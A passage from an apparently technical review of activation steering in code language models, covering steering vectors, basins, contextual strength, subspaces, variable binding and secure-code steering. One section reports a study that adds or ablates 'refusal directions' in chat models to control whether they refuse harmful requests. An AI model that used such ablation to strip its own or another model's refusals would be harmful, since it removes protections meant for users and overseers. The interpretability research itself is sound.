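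None of the three steering methods consistently improved the answers. On 256 test problems, steering attention heads with the difference in means corrected at most five answers and spoiled four others. The optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, and probe directions applied to all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Changing the layer, token position, strength or sign did not reliably help, and steering repeatedly during the search mostly spoiled more answers.

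The counts are small, but they limit how large the benefit could be. The optimised vector produced a net gain of two answers, with a 95% margin of error of about five or six, so it is unlikely to improve accuracy by more than about three percentage points.

Timing may explain some of the gap. The probe is most accurate near the end, when the model has written most of its search. At the beginning, when steering could still change the whole search, the probe has much less information to work with. Similarly, a probe could be used to identify a nearly finished program as correct without providing a way to make the model choose the right algorithm.

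The failure of direct optimisation is harder to explain than the failure of a probe, because direct optimisation uses the gradient of the output. However, the experiment covered only one small model on one task. Nwadike and colleagues also cite studies in which steering reasoning models away from excessive reflection improved their answers, so a vector may improve correctness by changing a habit, without representing correctness.

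For error handling, a researcher should rescale the vectors from all three methods to the same length and sweep the same layers and strengths for each. The researcher should choose the settings on one set of prompts and test them on another. If only one method works, the other two failed at least partly because of the method.

### Later layers that undo the push

A small change to an activation may disappear before it reaches the output. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for this effect in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They rotated an activation x towards another direction while keeping its length constant:

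x(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + û sin θ)

Here, x̂ and û are perpendicular unit vectors. The researchers passed the points on this circle through several layers and measured how fast the output changed with the angle θ. Where the output changes slowly, the layers compress differences between nearby activations. Activations from real text tended to lie in such regions, called *basins*, with a barrier between them where the output changed faster. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones generally shared a basin.

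In a one-dimensional toy model of how a basin affects steering, −1 represents Python, 1 represents C++, and each later layer replaces x with (3x − x³)/2. Steering adds a push to the starting value, x = −1.

| Push | Position after the push | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.57 | −0.76 | −0.92 |
| 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 2.9 | 1.90 | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.93 |

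The small push fades, the medium one changes the language, and the largest overshoots, returning the model to Python. A probe could read the language perfectly from x, even though a tiny push has almost no effect because the derivative of each layer's output at −1 is zero.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on natural language by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. Their steering vector was the mean layer 16 activation on Chinese Wikipedia articles minus the mean on English ones. They added it to activations from English text and checked whether the most probable next token was Chinese. Some tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language, so the percentages below don't add up to 100.

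| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled difference in means | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength on tuning data | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive strength | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each activation | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

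The adaptive method chooses the strength that places each activation at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. It gained only about one percentage point over a tuned fixed strength on Wikipedia and three on other web text. This supports a role for basins, but most of the possible improvement on Wikipedia remains unexplained. The experiment also tests only the next token, not whether the model goes on to write good Chinese.

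In the final row, choosing the best strength for each activation, with the direction unchanged, removed about three quarters of the non-Chinese tokens that the unscaled vector left on Wikipedia. Most of those failures therefore came from the strength, not the direction.

If programming language has a basin, a model would keep writing Python as the steering strength rises and then switch abruptly to C++. Prompts may switch at different strengths, which would make their average rise smoothly, so each prompt needs its own curve. The steady rise in Rahman and colleagues' test with Matplotlib and Seaborn therefore isn't evidence against basins.

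The researcher can also track the effect of steering through the later layers by subtracting the original activation from the steered one at each layer and projecting the difference onto v. If the projection shrinks and the output stays the same, later layers may be undoing the intervention, or they may be rotating the information into another direction. The total length of the difference helps distinguish these two cases. If the projection persists to the last layers but the program doesn't change, the model probably doesn't use v for the property.

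A random vector can be a weak control for a steering vector because it can move an activation into a region that real text never produces, where later layers may treat it differently. A stronger control is the difference in mean activations between two groups of real prompts that don't differ systematically in the property, rescaled to the steering vector's length.

### One strength for every prompt

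The standard steering formula adds the same vector αv everywhere, so it turns a short activation further towards the property's direction v than a long one at the same starting angle. Suppose v has length 1, α is 10, and two activations perpendicular to v have lengths 10 and 40. Steering raises their cosine similarities with v from 0 to 0.71 and 0.24, respectively.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of an activation's angle and length in seven models, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in natural language. Rescaling every activation to length 1 only slightly reduced the probes' accuracy, whereas probes that used only the length were close to chance. The angle therefore carried nearly all the readable information about these concepts.

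Length still affected the quality of the output. Aparin and Gaintseva steered with

h′ = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

where r is the original length, s is the steering direction and γ is the desired cosine similarity with it. The vector u is the direction of the rest of the activation, and β changes the total length. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Across the values of β they tested, the scores for the target concepts stayed within about 2.5 percentage points.

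The proposed explanation is that strong steering leaves less room for other information. At γ = 0.7 and β = 1, the part of the activation outside the steering direction has length 0.71r. Increasing β to 1.2 raises this to 0.86r. In code, too little room might cause undefined names or unclosed brackets in programs that are still recognisably in the target language. Measuring the compile rate for each combination of angle and length would test this directly.

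#### Strengths that depend on the context

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, kept the direction fixed but let the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

The direction d comes from a probe. The vector c and the constant c₀ determine how strongly to push at each layer and token. The researchers learned c and c₀ from ten prompts with desired completions, without changing the model's weights.

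One of their 11 tasks was to make a model solve LeetCode problems in C++ when the prompt didn't specify a language. They found d by comparing requests for C++ with requests for Python. Averaged over four models, the score rose from 57.0% with a fixed steering strength to 62.5% with a varying one. With 50 test problems per model, this difference could be due to chance. The gains were much larger for step-by-step arithmetic (34 points) and for avoiding repetition (35 points).

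Varying the steering strength should mainly help with programs that were steered too weakly or too strongly. Compile and test rates would show this better than one average score.

The random directions gave the most surprising result. These are the average scores over all 11 tasks:

| Direction and strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, fixed | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Probe direction, varying | 86.5% | 83.6% |
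| Random direction, fixed | 32.0% | 24.7% |
| Random direction, varying | 72.4% | 63.1% |

On six tasks, including LeetCode, random directions with a varying strength were competitive with the probe directions. This is possible because c is trained to adjust the strength to the context. Even a random direction usually has some effect on the output, and training can combine many such effects across layers and tokens. Successful contextual steering towards C++ is therefore not evidence that d represents C++. The proper control is a random d with its own trained c and c₀, not a random vector at a fixed strength.

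The concepts could sometimes be read from random directions too. In Qwen2.5-7B, projecting onto random directions gave an accuracy of 66% averaged across layers and 92% at the best layer for each task, compared with 96% and 99% for the probe directions. High accuracy at one selected layer is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special, unless random directions do much worse when their layer is selected the same way.

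Varying the steering strength has a practical advantage for code. In one natural-language example, the method made one field of a structured output more positive and another more negative, and copied a third unchanged. A similar method might add exception handling around a file access without adding it to the arithmetic that follows. A fixed strength could do this only if the model already distinguished between the two itself.

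To find out whether strength is the problem, a researcher can record, for each prompt, the lowest strength α that produces the target property and the highest at which the program still passes its tests. If one prompt works between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 5, the direction works for both, but no single strength does. If no strength produces the property in a working program for a given prompt, adjusting α alone can't help.

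### Whether a better vector would have worked

A steering vector may fail because it is a poor estimate of a direction that does exist, which would be consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's simulation, recovery of the known direction was poor when the groups were poorly separated, which makes this explanation plausible. Braun's results with seven types of prompt are also compatible with it, because vectors can look quite different but share a useful component if each contains different noise.

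This suggests a test that takes little compute: averaging vectors from different prompt styles and steering with the average at a fixed length. If seven vectors each combined the same true direction with an equal amount of independent, perpendicular noise, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true direction and 0.5 with the other vectors. Their average would have a similarity of 0.94 with the true direction. If averaging doesn't improve steering, independent noise is probably not the main problem.

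A better estimate of the direction does not always improve steering. Hsu and colleagues compared three ways of finding the direction at a fixed steering strength, including the difference in means and the non-linear method that did best in the *Science* study of program translation. In three of their four models, the methods' average scores differed by less than four percentage points. Varying the strength usually made a much larger difference. Gao and colleagues attribute the variation between prompts to geometry rather than bad vectors, but their theory allows an ideal vector for each prompt, so it is mainly an argument against using one vector for all prompts.

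The reply also needs limits, because there is always another layer, token or estimation method to try, and no finite number of failures can prove that a direction doesn't exist. A testable version would fix these choices and the range of steering strengths in advance. The researcher could then optimise a vector on training prompts and test it on new ones, counting success as working programs with the target property. The researcher should also test whether projections onto the vector can detect the property in code produced without steering.

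| Steering on new prompts | Reading on new prompts | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The earlier vector was a bad estimate |
| Works | Fails | The vector controls the output without representing the property |
| Fails | Works | The property is readable, but this vector does not control it |
| Fails | Fails | No evidence for a general direction at this layer |

The reply is most convincing for properties that look similar in every output. The same vector can steer a model towards C++ whether the program sorts a list or opens a file. Correctness is different because each task needs its own algorithm, and no fixed vector can contain all of them. A fixed vector could at most make the model use its existing abilities better, as the type prediction vector seems to do. Error handling is an intermediate case. A fixed vector might make a model more likely to deal with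 a missing file, but the model would still have to work out from the program whether to return a default, try again or report the error.

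## Properties that need more than one fixed direction

The usual steering vector makes the same change to every activation, which may be too simple even for a property that the model represents clearly. The property's values could span several dimensions or follow a curve. A property with a single name, such as security, could be several narrower properties. Some properties are relations, like the one between a variable and its type. The right change could also depend on the rest of the program.

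### Subspaces and curves

A property can need several directions without being an exception to the linear representation hypothesis. In their 2025 paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues reserve that status for features they call *irreducible*. A feature with several coordinates is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into lower-dimensional parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Two parts a and b are independent if

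p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

Suppose a model has a separate direction for each of ten programming languages, and only one is active at a time. Together the directions span several dimensions, but the programming-language feature is reducible.

The eight types that Gorgone and Carcassi's probes distinguished might also be reducible. They are four basic types and lists of each, so a model could add one "list" vector to the vector for the element type. In that case,

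h̄(list of integers) − h̄(integer) = h̄(list of strings) − h̄(string)

and likewise for the other two types. The eight averages would span four dimensions, compared with seven if they had no such structure. Gorgone and Carcassi's programs would be enough to check this.

The days of the week are irreducible in models that represent them as a circle, because the value of one coordinate restricts the value of the other however the circle is rotated. Engels and colleagues found that intervening on these circles changed how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

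A difference in means would miss this structure. The seven steps from each day to the next lead back to the start, so their average, the vector for "one day later", is zero. A rotation of about 51 degrees would take each day to the next.

Programming language, typing and error handling are not cyclic, but a code model could represent an ordered property, such as how deeply a line is nested, along a curve. The step from depth 0 to depth 1 would then point in a different direction from the step from 3 to 4. No published study seems to have tested programming language, typing or error handling for irreducibility.

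#### Measuring the steering dimension

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions it takes to control a behaviour. They studied chat models that refuse requests, not code. For each kind of refusal, they computed the difference in activations for 200 contrasting pairs and extracted k directions from these differences, with k set to 1, 2, 3 or 5. They then added the directions or ablated all of them at once:

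h′ = h + Vᵀa  or  h′ = h − Ph

The rows of V are the k directions, a contains a strength for each, and P projects onto the subspace they span. The steering dimension is t if control improves as k rises to t and then levels off, for both addition and ablation. A response counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal. In Llama, using more than three directions brought little further improvement, and ablation did not work. In Qwen, ablation changed the behaviour but made many responses incoherent.

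The data may explain part of the contrast. Wang and colleagues derived the directions for harmful requests from prompts, before any reply, but for general refusal they used the activation at the end of a finished reply. That activation may encode that the model has refused without containing what would make it refuse, just as activations on C++ code can encode the context language without determining the output language. Failure with five dimensions also does not imply that six would succeed.

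Increasing k affects the two interventions differently. With addition, the experimenter can set the strength of any extra direction to zero. The best achievable score therefore cannot fall, so only the point where it levels off is informative. Ablation has no strengths to adjust, so a larger subspace removes more of the activation, which can damage abilities unrelated to the behaviour.

Searching for the best strengths also biases the comparison. Trying five strengths for a single direction gives five settings, but trying every combination of five strengths across five directions gives 3,125, and the best of these may look good by chance. A fair comparison would try the same number of settings for every k and score the chosen setting on new prompts.

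A researcher could measure the steering dimension of failure handling with the paired prompts proposed earlier for finding a single vector. A program would count as a success if it passed both its ordinary tests and those with injected faults. If successes level off at k = 1, different kinds of handler probably share a direction. If they rise until k = 3, the three directions might correspond to returning a default, retrying and reporting the error, which the researcher could check by counting how many handlers of each kind each direction adds.

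The ablation test would need one set of prompts that explicitly ask for error handling and another for which the model adds it without being asked. The refusal results suggest that requested and unrequested error handling could have different dimensions, because a model may follow an explicit instruction through a different mechanism.

#### A correctness subspace for hardware code

Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026), in *CASS-RTL*, steered models with a subspace while they wrote register-transfer level code, which describes how a chip moves data between its registers on each tick of the clock. They first looked for attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that respond to correctness. For each head, they measured how much its attention pattern differed between a correct and an incorrect program, and subtracted the difference between two correct programs written in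 different ways:

score = D(correct, incorrect) − D(correct, other correct)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The subtraction is meant to remove differences of style, which are also a problem for correctness directions in ordinary code.

The researchers joined the outputs of the 30 highest-scoring heads at the end of each program into one long vector x and used principal component analysis to find a subspace. During generation, they applied

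x′ = x + α(Pμ − Px)

where μ is the average for correct programs and P projects onto the subspace. With α = 0.3, the part of x inside the subspace moves 30% of the way towards the average. The change is large for an activation far from the average and zero for one already there, so it is not a fixed vector.

The baseline, inference-time intervention (ITI), pushes each of 30 attention heads along its own difference in means. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt or within ten.

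| Benchmark | Model | Attempts | Unsteered | ITI | Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VerilogEval** | CodeLlama 7B | 1 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| | CodeLlama 7B | 10 | 24.3 | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1 | 37.1 | 44.8 | 48.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 10 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 56.4 |
| | CodeV | 10 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
| **CVDP** | CodeLlama 7B | 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
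| | CodeV | 1 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |

These results are much better than those Tahimic and Cheng obtained by steering Gemma 2 2B towards correct Python. Some of the differences are small in absolute terms, though. The CVDP percentages are consistent with a test set of 78 problems, so Qwen would have solved 8 without steering, 10 with ITI and 13 with the subspace.

The results also don't show that correctness needs a subspace. ITI differs from the subspace method in using a single direction, but also in how it selects heads and in adding a fixed push. Akyash and colleagues do not state the dimension of their subspace. A better comparison would keep the heads and the update rule the same and vary only the number of dimensions.

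The method for constructing the subspace is also surprising, because it removes the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect programs. Before the principal component analysis, the method subtracts the correct programs' average from each correct program's activation, and does the same for the incorrect programs. For example, if the correct programs have activations (2, 3) and (2, −3) and the incorrect ones have (0, 3) and (0, −3), only the second coordinate varies after the subtraction. A one-dimensional subspace would therefore omit the first coordinate, which separates correct from incorrect programs.

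The real data must differ somewhat from this, because the two groups formed visibly separate clusters along the first two components. Even so, steering may work partly by making unusual activations more typical. Disabling the selected heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling random ones, which is evidence that those heads matter for writing correct code. There was no similar comparison between the subspace and a random one.

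### A family of narrower properties

Security overlaps with failure handling, since a secure program often has to reject bad input, but it also includes much else, such as choosing a safe way to hash passwords. Researchers have steered models towards secure code using either one general vector or a separate vector for each kind of vulnerability.

#### One vector from Python

Wendlinger and colleagues computed their vector from 50 pairs of Python snippets, each with a vulnerable version and a corrected one. Each prompt showed both snippets, labelled A and B, and asked the model to choose. The vector was the average difference between the activations at the secure and insecure answers, so the code in the prompt was the same for both answers. They added this vector at one layer, with a strength of 1, whatever programming language the model was writing.

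They tested it on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts in Python, C and C++. An output counted as secure and correct if it passed the functional tests and two static analysers, which inspect code without running it, reported no vulnerabilities.

| Model | Secure and correct, unsteered | Secure and correct, steered | Correct, unsteered | Correct, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0% | 34.9% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
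| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 52.9% | 75.9% | 78.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% | 48.7% | 73.2% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.8% | 60.3% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.1% | 48.2% | 68.1% | 65.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 45.5% | 46.4% | 73.0% | 72.9% |

Steering increased the share of secure, correct programs in every model, although the gain for StarCoder2 is within the reported margins of error. Those margins come from ten runs on the same 91 prompts, so they do not measure how the results might vary on other prompts.

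Unlike most steering studies of code, this one also tests random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Steering raised the result for Llama 3.1 from 49.7% to 52.9%, while five random vectors averaged 49.0%, so the gain depends on the direction. A comment in the prompt that emphasised security gave 46.2%.

The vector also generalizes somewhat across languages. The security vectors from Python and C++ had cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.95, depending on the model, and those from Python and Java between 0.58 and 0.88. On CWEval, a second benchmark that also includes Go and JavaScript, the Python vector raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct in all four models tested, for example from 13.6% to 16.8% in Llama 3.1. The published results combine the languages, so they don't establish that the vector worked in Go.

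Wendlinger and colleagues studied narrower properties within security. They trained a linear classifier on a two-dimensional projection of Llama 3.1's activations to distinguish four groups of vulnerabilities, including improper input validation and improper memory handling. The classifier's F1 score peaked at 0.72 in layer 14. They write that these narrower concepts emerge around layers 20 to 25, but its F1 scores there are below 0.5. The projection may discard useful information in those layers.

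The general vector did not protect against every weakness. Wendlinger and colleagues list results for ten categories. Steered Llama 3.1 wrote only secure programs in three of them and no secure ones in two others, although most of the programs in those two worked. There are no unsteered figures for comparison, and some categories have very few tasks. Still, the general vector left weaknesses that a more specific one might prevent.

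#### A correction for each kind of vulnerability

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) trains a linear probe and computes a correction vector for every type of vulnerability. Before each new token, the method runs the probes in turn and adds a type's correction only if its probe detects a risk. Leaving aside the order in which it applies the corrections, the update is

h′ = h + α(t) Σⱼ gⱼ(h) vⱼ

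where vⱼ is the correction for type j, gⱼ(h) is 1 if its probe detects a risk and 0 otherwise, and α(t) is a strength that can change during generation.

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* reports an 8.9% increase in the security ratio of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and a 2.1% increase in the share of HumanEval problems it solves at the first attempt. These gains cannot be compared directly with those of the general vector because the model, benchmarks and measure of security differ.

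If all the probes always detected a risk, the method would add the sum of the corrections everywhere, and that sum is a single vector. Several directions can therefore help only because the probes switch them on selectively. A fair comparison would test the general vector with and without such a switch, then compare the sum of the specific vectors with the same vectors on their own switches. If the general vector with a switch does as well as the full mixture, the benefit comes from when the correction is added, and there is no need to divide security into types.

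Failure handling could similarly need a family of directions. One probe might detect that a file may be missing and another that a string may not be a number, each with its own correction. The probes would also stop the model from adding handlers where nothing can fail, such as around simple arithmetic.

### Types that belong to particular variables

A program can contain an integer `x` and a variable `y` that may be `None`. A vector for "integer" and a vector for "nullable" can represent that both types occur, but not which variable has which. If the activation contains only their sum,

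τ(integer) + τ(nullable)

it is the same when `x` is nullable and `y` is the integer. Adding a vector for each name doesn't help, because the sum of all four vectors is still the same in both programs.

One solution, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, multiplies each name vector by its type vector before adding:

B = n(x) τ(integer)ᵀ + n(y) τ(nullable)ᵀ

With n(x) = (1, 0), n(y) = (0, 1), τ(integer) = (1, 0) and τ(nullable) = (0, 1), this gives

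B = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

If the types are exchanged, B becomes [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Multiplying n(x)ᵀ by B selects the first row, which gives the type of `x`. An experimenter would add [[−1, 1], [0, 0]] to make `x` nullable without affecting `y`. Making `y` nullable when it is an integer would require the same numbers in the second row instead, so no single vector makes both changes separately.

A transformer keeps an activation for every token, so it can also store the type of `x` at the token `x` and the type of `y` at the token `y`, using the same type vectors in both places. The position of each vector then identifies which variable has that type.

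Wu, Geiger and Millière found a mechanism of this kind in their 2025 paper *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a transformer on programs that assign numbers to variables, or variables to each other, and asked it for the value of one variable. Here is a short program of this kind:

```python
a = 5
c = 2
b = a
d = b
```

To find the value of `d`, the model has to trace it through `b` to `a` and ignore `c`. The programs required up to four such steps. During training, the model first predicted numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally learned to follow the chain. Interventions on the trained model indicated that it used the residual stream as an addressable memory, with attention heads moving information between tokens.

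This model was trained only for that task, and it tracked numbers, not types. Still, the result suggests that where an experimenter adds a steering vector can matter as much as the vector's direction. Rahman and colleagues added their vectors to every token, which makes sense for a programming language because the language applies to the whole program. Adding a "nullable minus integer" vector to every token would push every variable toward nullable at once.

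A better test would add the vector only at the tokens for `x` and count the `None` checks the model then writes for `x` and for `y`. If the activation at a later token already contains a copy of the type of `x`, changing the activation at the original token will not update that copy. The probe for nullable values accounts for this dependence on position by reading the activation at a particular use of a variable.

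In 2022, well before the recent steering experiments, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues published *AST-Probe*, a method for recovering a program's whole abstract syntax tree from a model's activations. The tree records relations between parts of the code, such as which expressions belong to which statements, or that a `return` line sits inside a particular try block. The researchers found a subspace with this information in five pretrained models. The information was clearest in the middle layers, and the subspace had far fewer dimensions than the full activations.

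A projection onto one direction cannot recover a whole syntax tree, because the tree's structure lies in the relations between tokens. *AST-Probe* recovers the tree from a subspace of a model's hidden representations. This is evidence that models store the information error handling depends on, such as which statements a handler covers, but it does not show that models use this subspace when they write code.

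### Changes that depend on the context

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, replace the steering vector with small trained changes to a model's attention layers. Each layer has four matrices, which compute its queries, keys, values and output. The method changes each matrix W to

W′ = W + ABᵀ

where A and B are narrow enough that the change has a rank of at most 16. Training uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one that expresses a requested concept and one that does not, and makes the first response more likely. The prompt states the concept in words, so the same trained matrices can handle concepts that did not occur in training.

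The matrices stay fixed after training, but their effect varies. In the simplest case, the attention score between tokens i and j changes by

δᵢⱼ = zᵢ M zⱼᵀ / √d

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the activations at the two tokens and M depends only on the weights. The same line of code can therefore receive a different change if the lines before it are different.

On AxBench, MetaSteer scored higher than prompting in all six models. On the combined score, which runs from 0 to 2, MetaSteer got 1.55 and prompting 1.32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and MetaSteer got 1.59 and prompting 1.53 in Qwen3-4B. The test included programming questions. When Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced the benchmark, prompting had beaten fixed vectors.

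This is a strong practical result, but it doesn't show that the concepts are non-linear. MetaSteer learned from examples produced by the AxBench project, while the prompting baseline had no such training. MetaSteer's main comparisons also don't include a fixed steering vector. In Gemma 2 2B, the concept score rose from 0.74 to 1.42, but the score for following the original instruction fell from 1.77 to 1.47. For code, a similar trade-off could produce a program in the requested style that does less of what the user asked for.

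#### Comparison with a fixed vector

Jafari and colleagues also compared MetaSteer with linear steering more directly. For 150 concepts in six models, they calculated the cosine similarity between MetaSteer's average change to the last-layer activation at the end of the prompt and an ordinary difference in means. The similarity was highest for broad changes, such as replying in Korean or in a particular format, and lower for concepts that affect how a response develops, such as contrasting two viewpoints.

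By analogy, a fixed vector should work better for a change of programming language than for error handling, which needs different code in different functions, but none of the 150 concepts concerned a programming language, type annotations or exceptions. Low agreement also isn't a reliable sign of complexity, since the group of concepts labelled as argumentative framing includes using the word "key" at least twice.

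Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement with one difference in means does not rule out another fixed direction. There is a further problem. By averaging MetaSteer's changes over prompts before the comparison, they removed the variation between contexts that the method is supposed to exploit. A better measure would use the individual changes d:

R = ‖mean of d‖² / mean of ‖d‖²

R is 1 if every prompt receives the same change, and gets closer to 0 the more the changes cancel out. A low value for error handling and a high one for programming language would support the idea that only error handling needs a context-dependent change. An experiment would also need to check whether the variation matters, by replacing each prompt's change with the average change and running the resulting programs.

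### How far linearity stretches

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can accept most of these examples. A subspace is still linear, because each of its coordinates is a projection and the experimenter can steer the model by adding a vector. The relation between a variable and its type also becomes linear once the variable is fixed, as the matrix B shows. The circle of weekdays lies in a plane, and the rotation that moves each day to the next is a linear map.

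This defence works for the claim that models store information linearly, but not for the stronger claim that one fixed vector can change the property in every program. Steering a bound type requires knowing which variable to change, and using separate corrections for different vulnerabilities requires knowing which one the program is at risk of. That information comes from the program, through a choice of token or a switch, not from the vector.

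A more flexible version of the hypothesis is also easier to satisfy by accident. If the activations of some programs lie in a k-dimensional space and have no special alignment, a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of up to k + 1 programs, even a random one. With 4,096-dimensional activations, that means up to 4,097 programs. Any 200 differences between activations also fit into a 200-dimensional subspace. Finding a subspace is therefore informative only if it has far fewer dimensions than there are examples and also works on new programs.

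Context-dependent changes have even more freedom. A rule that could choose any vector for every prompt might simply store the desired answers. This concern is practical, since Hsu and colleagues made random directions competitive on several tasks by training a context-dependent strength. Each added freedom therefore needs a control with the same freedom but without the proposed meaning.

| Added freedom | Matching control |
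|---|---|
| **More dimensions** | A subspace of the same size, computed from prompts that differ in something unrelated |
| **Separate vectors with switches** | The same vectors, with each switch following the probe for another type |
| **A chosen variable** | The same vector at the tokens of a different variable in the same program |
| **Trained, context-dependent changes** | The same training with the labels for the property shuffled |

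A completely random subspace would be too weak a control for ablation. Five random dimensions out of 4,096 contain, on average, about 0.1% of a vector's squared length, so removing them will usually have almost no effect.

A researcher could begin with a fixed vector for failure handling, then allow more dimensions, then let the change depend on the function. They should train all three versions on the same programs and try the same number of settings for each. If the fixed vector handles as many injected faults on new programs as the flexible versions do, the extra freedom isn't needed. If only the context-dependent version succeeds, and its shuffled control fails, that would be good evidence that one fixed direction cannot control how the model handles failure, at least at the layers and tokens tested.
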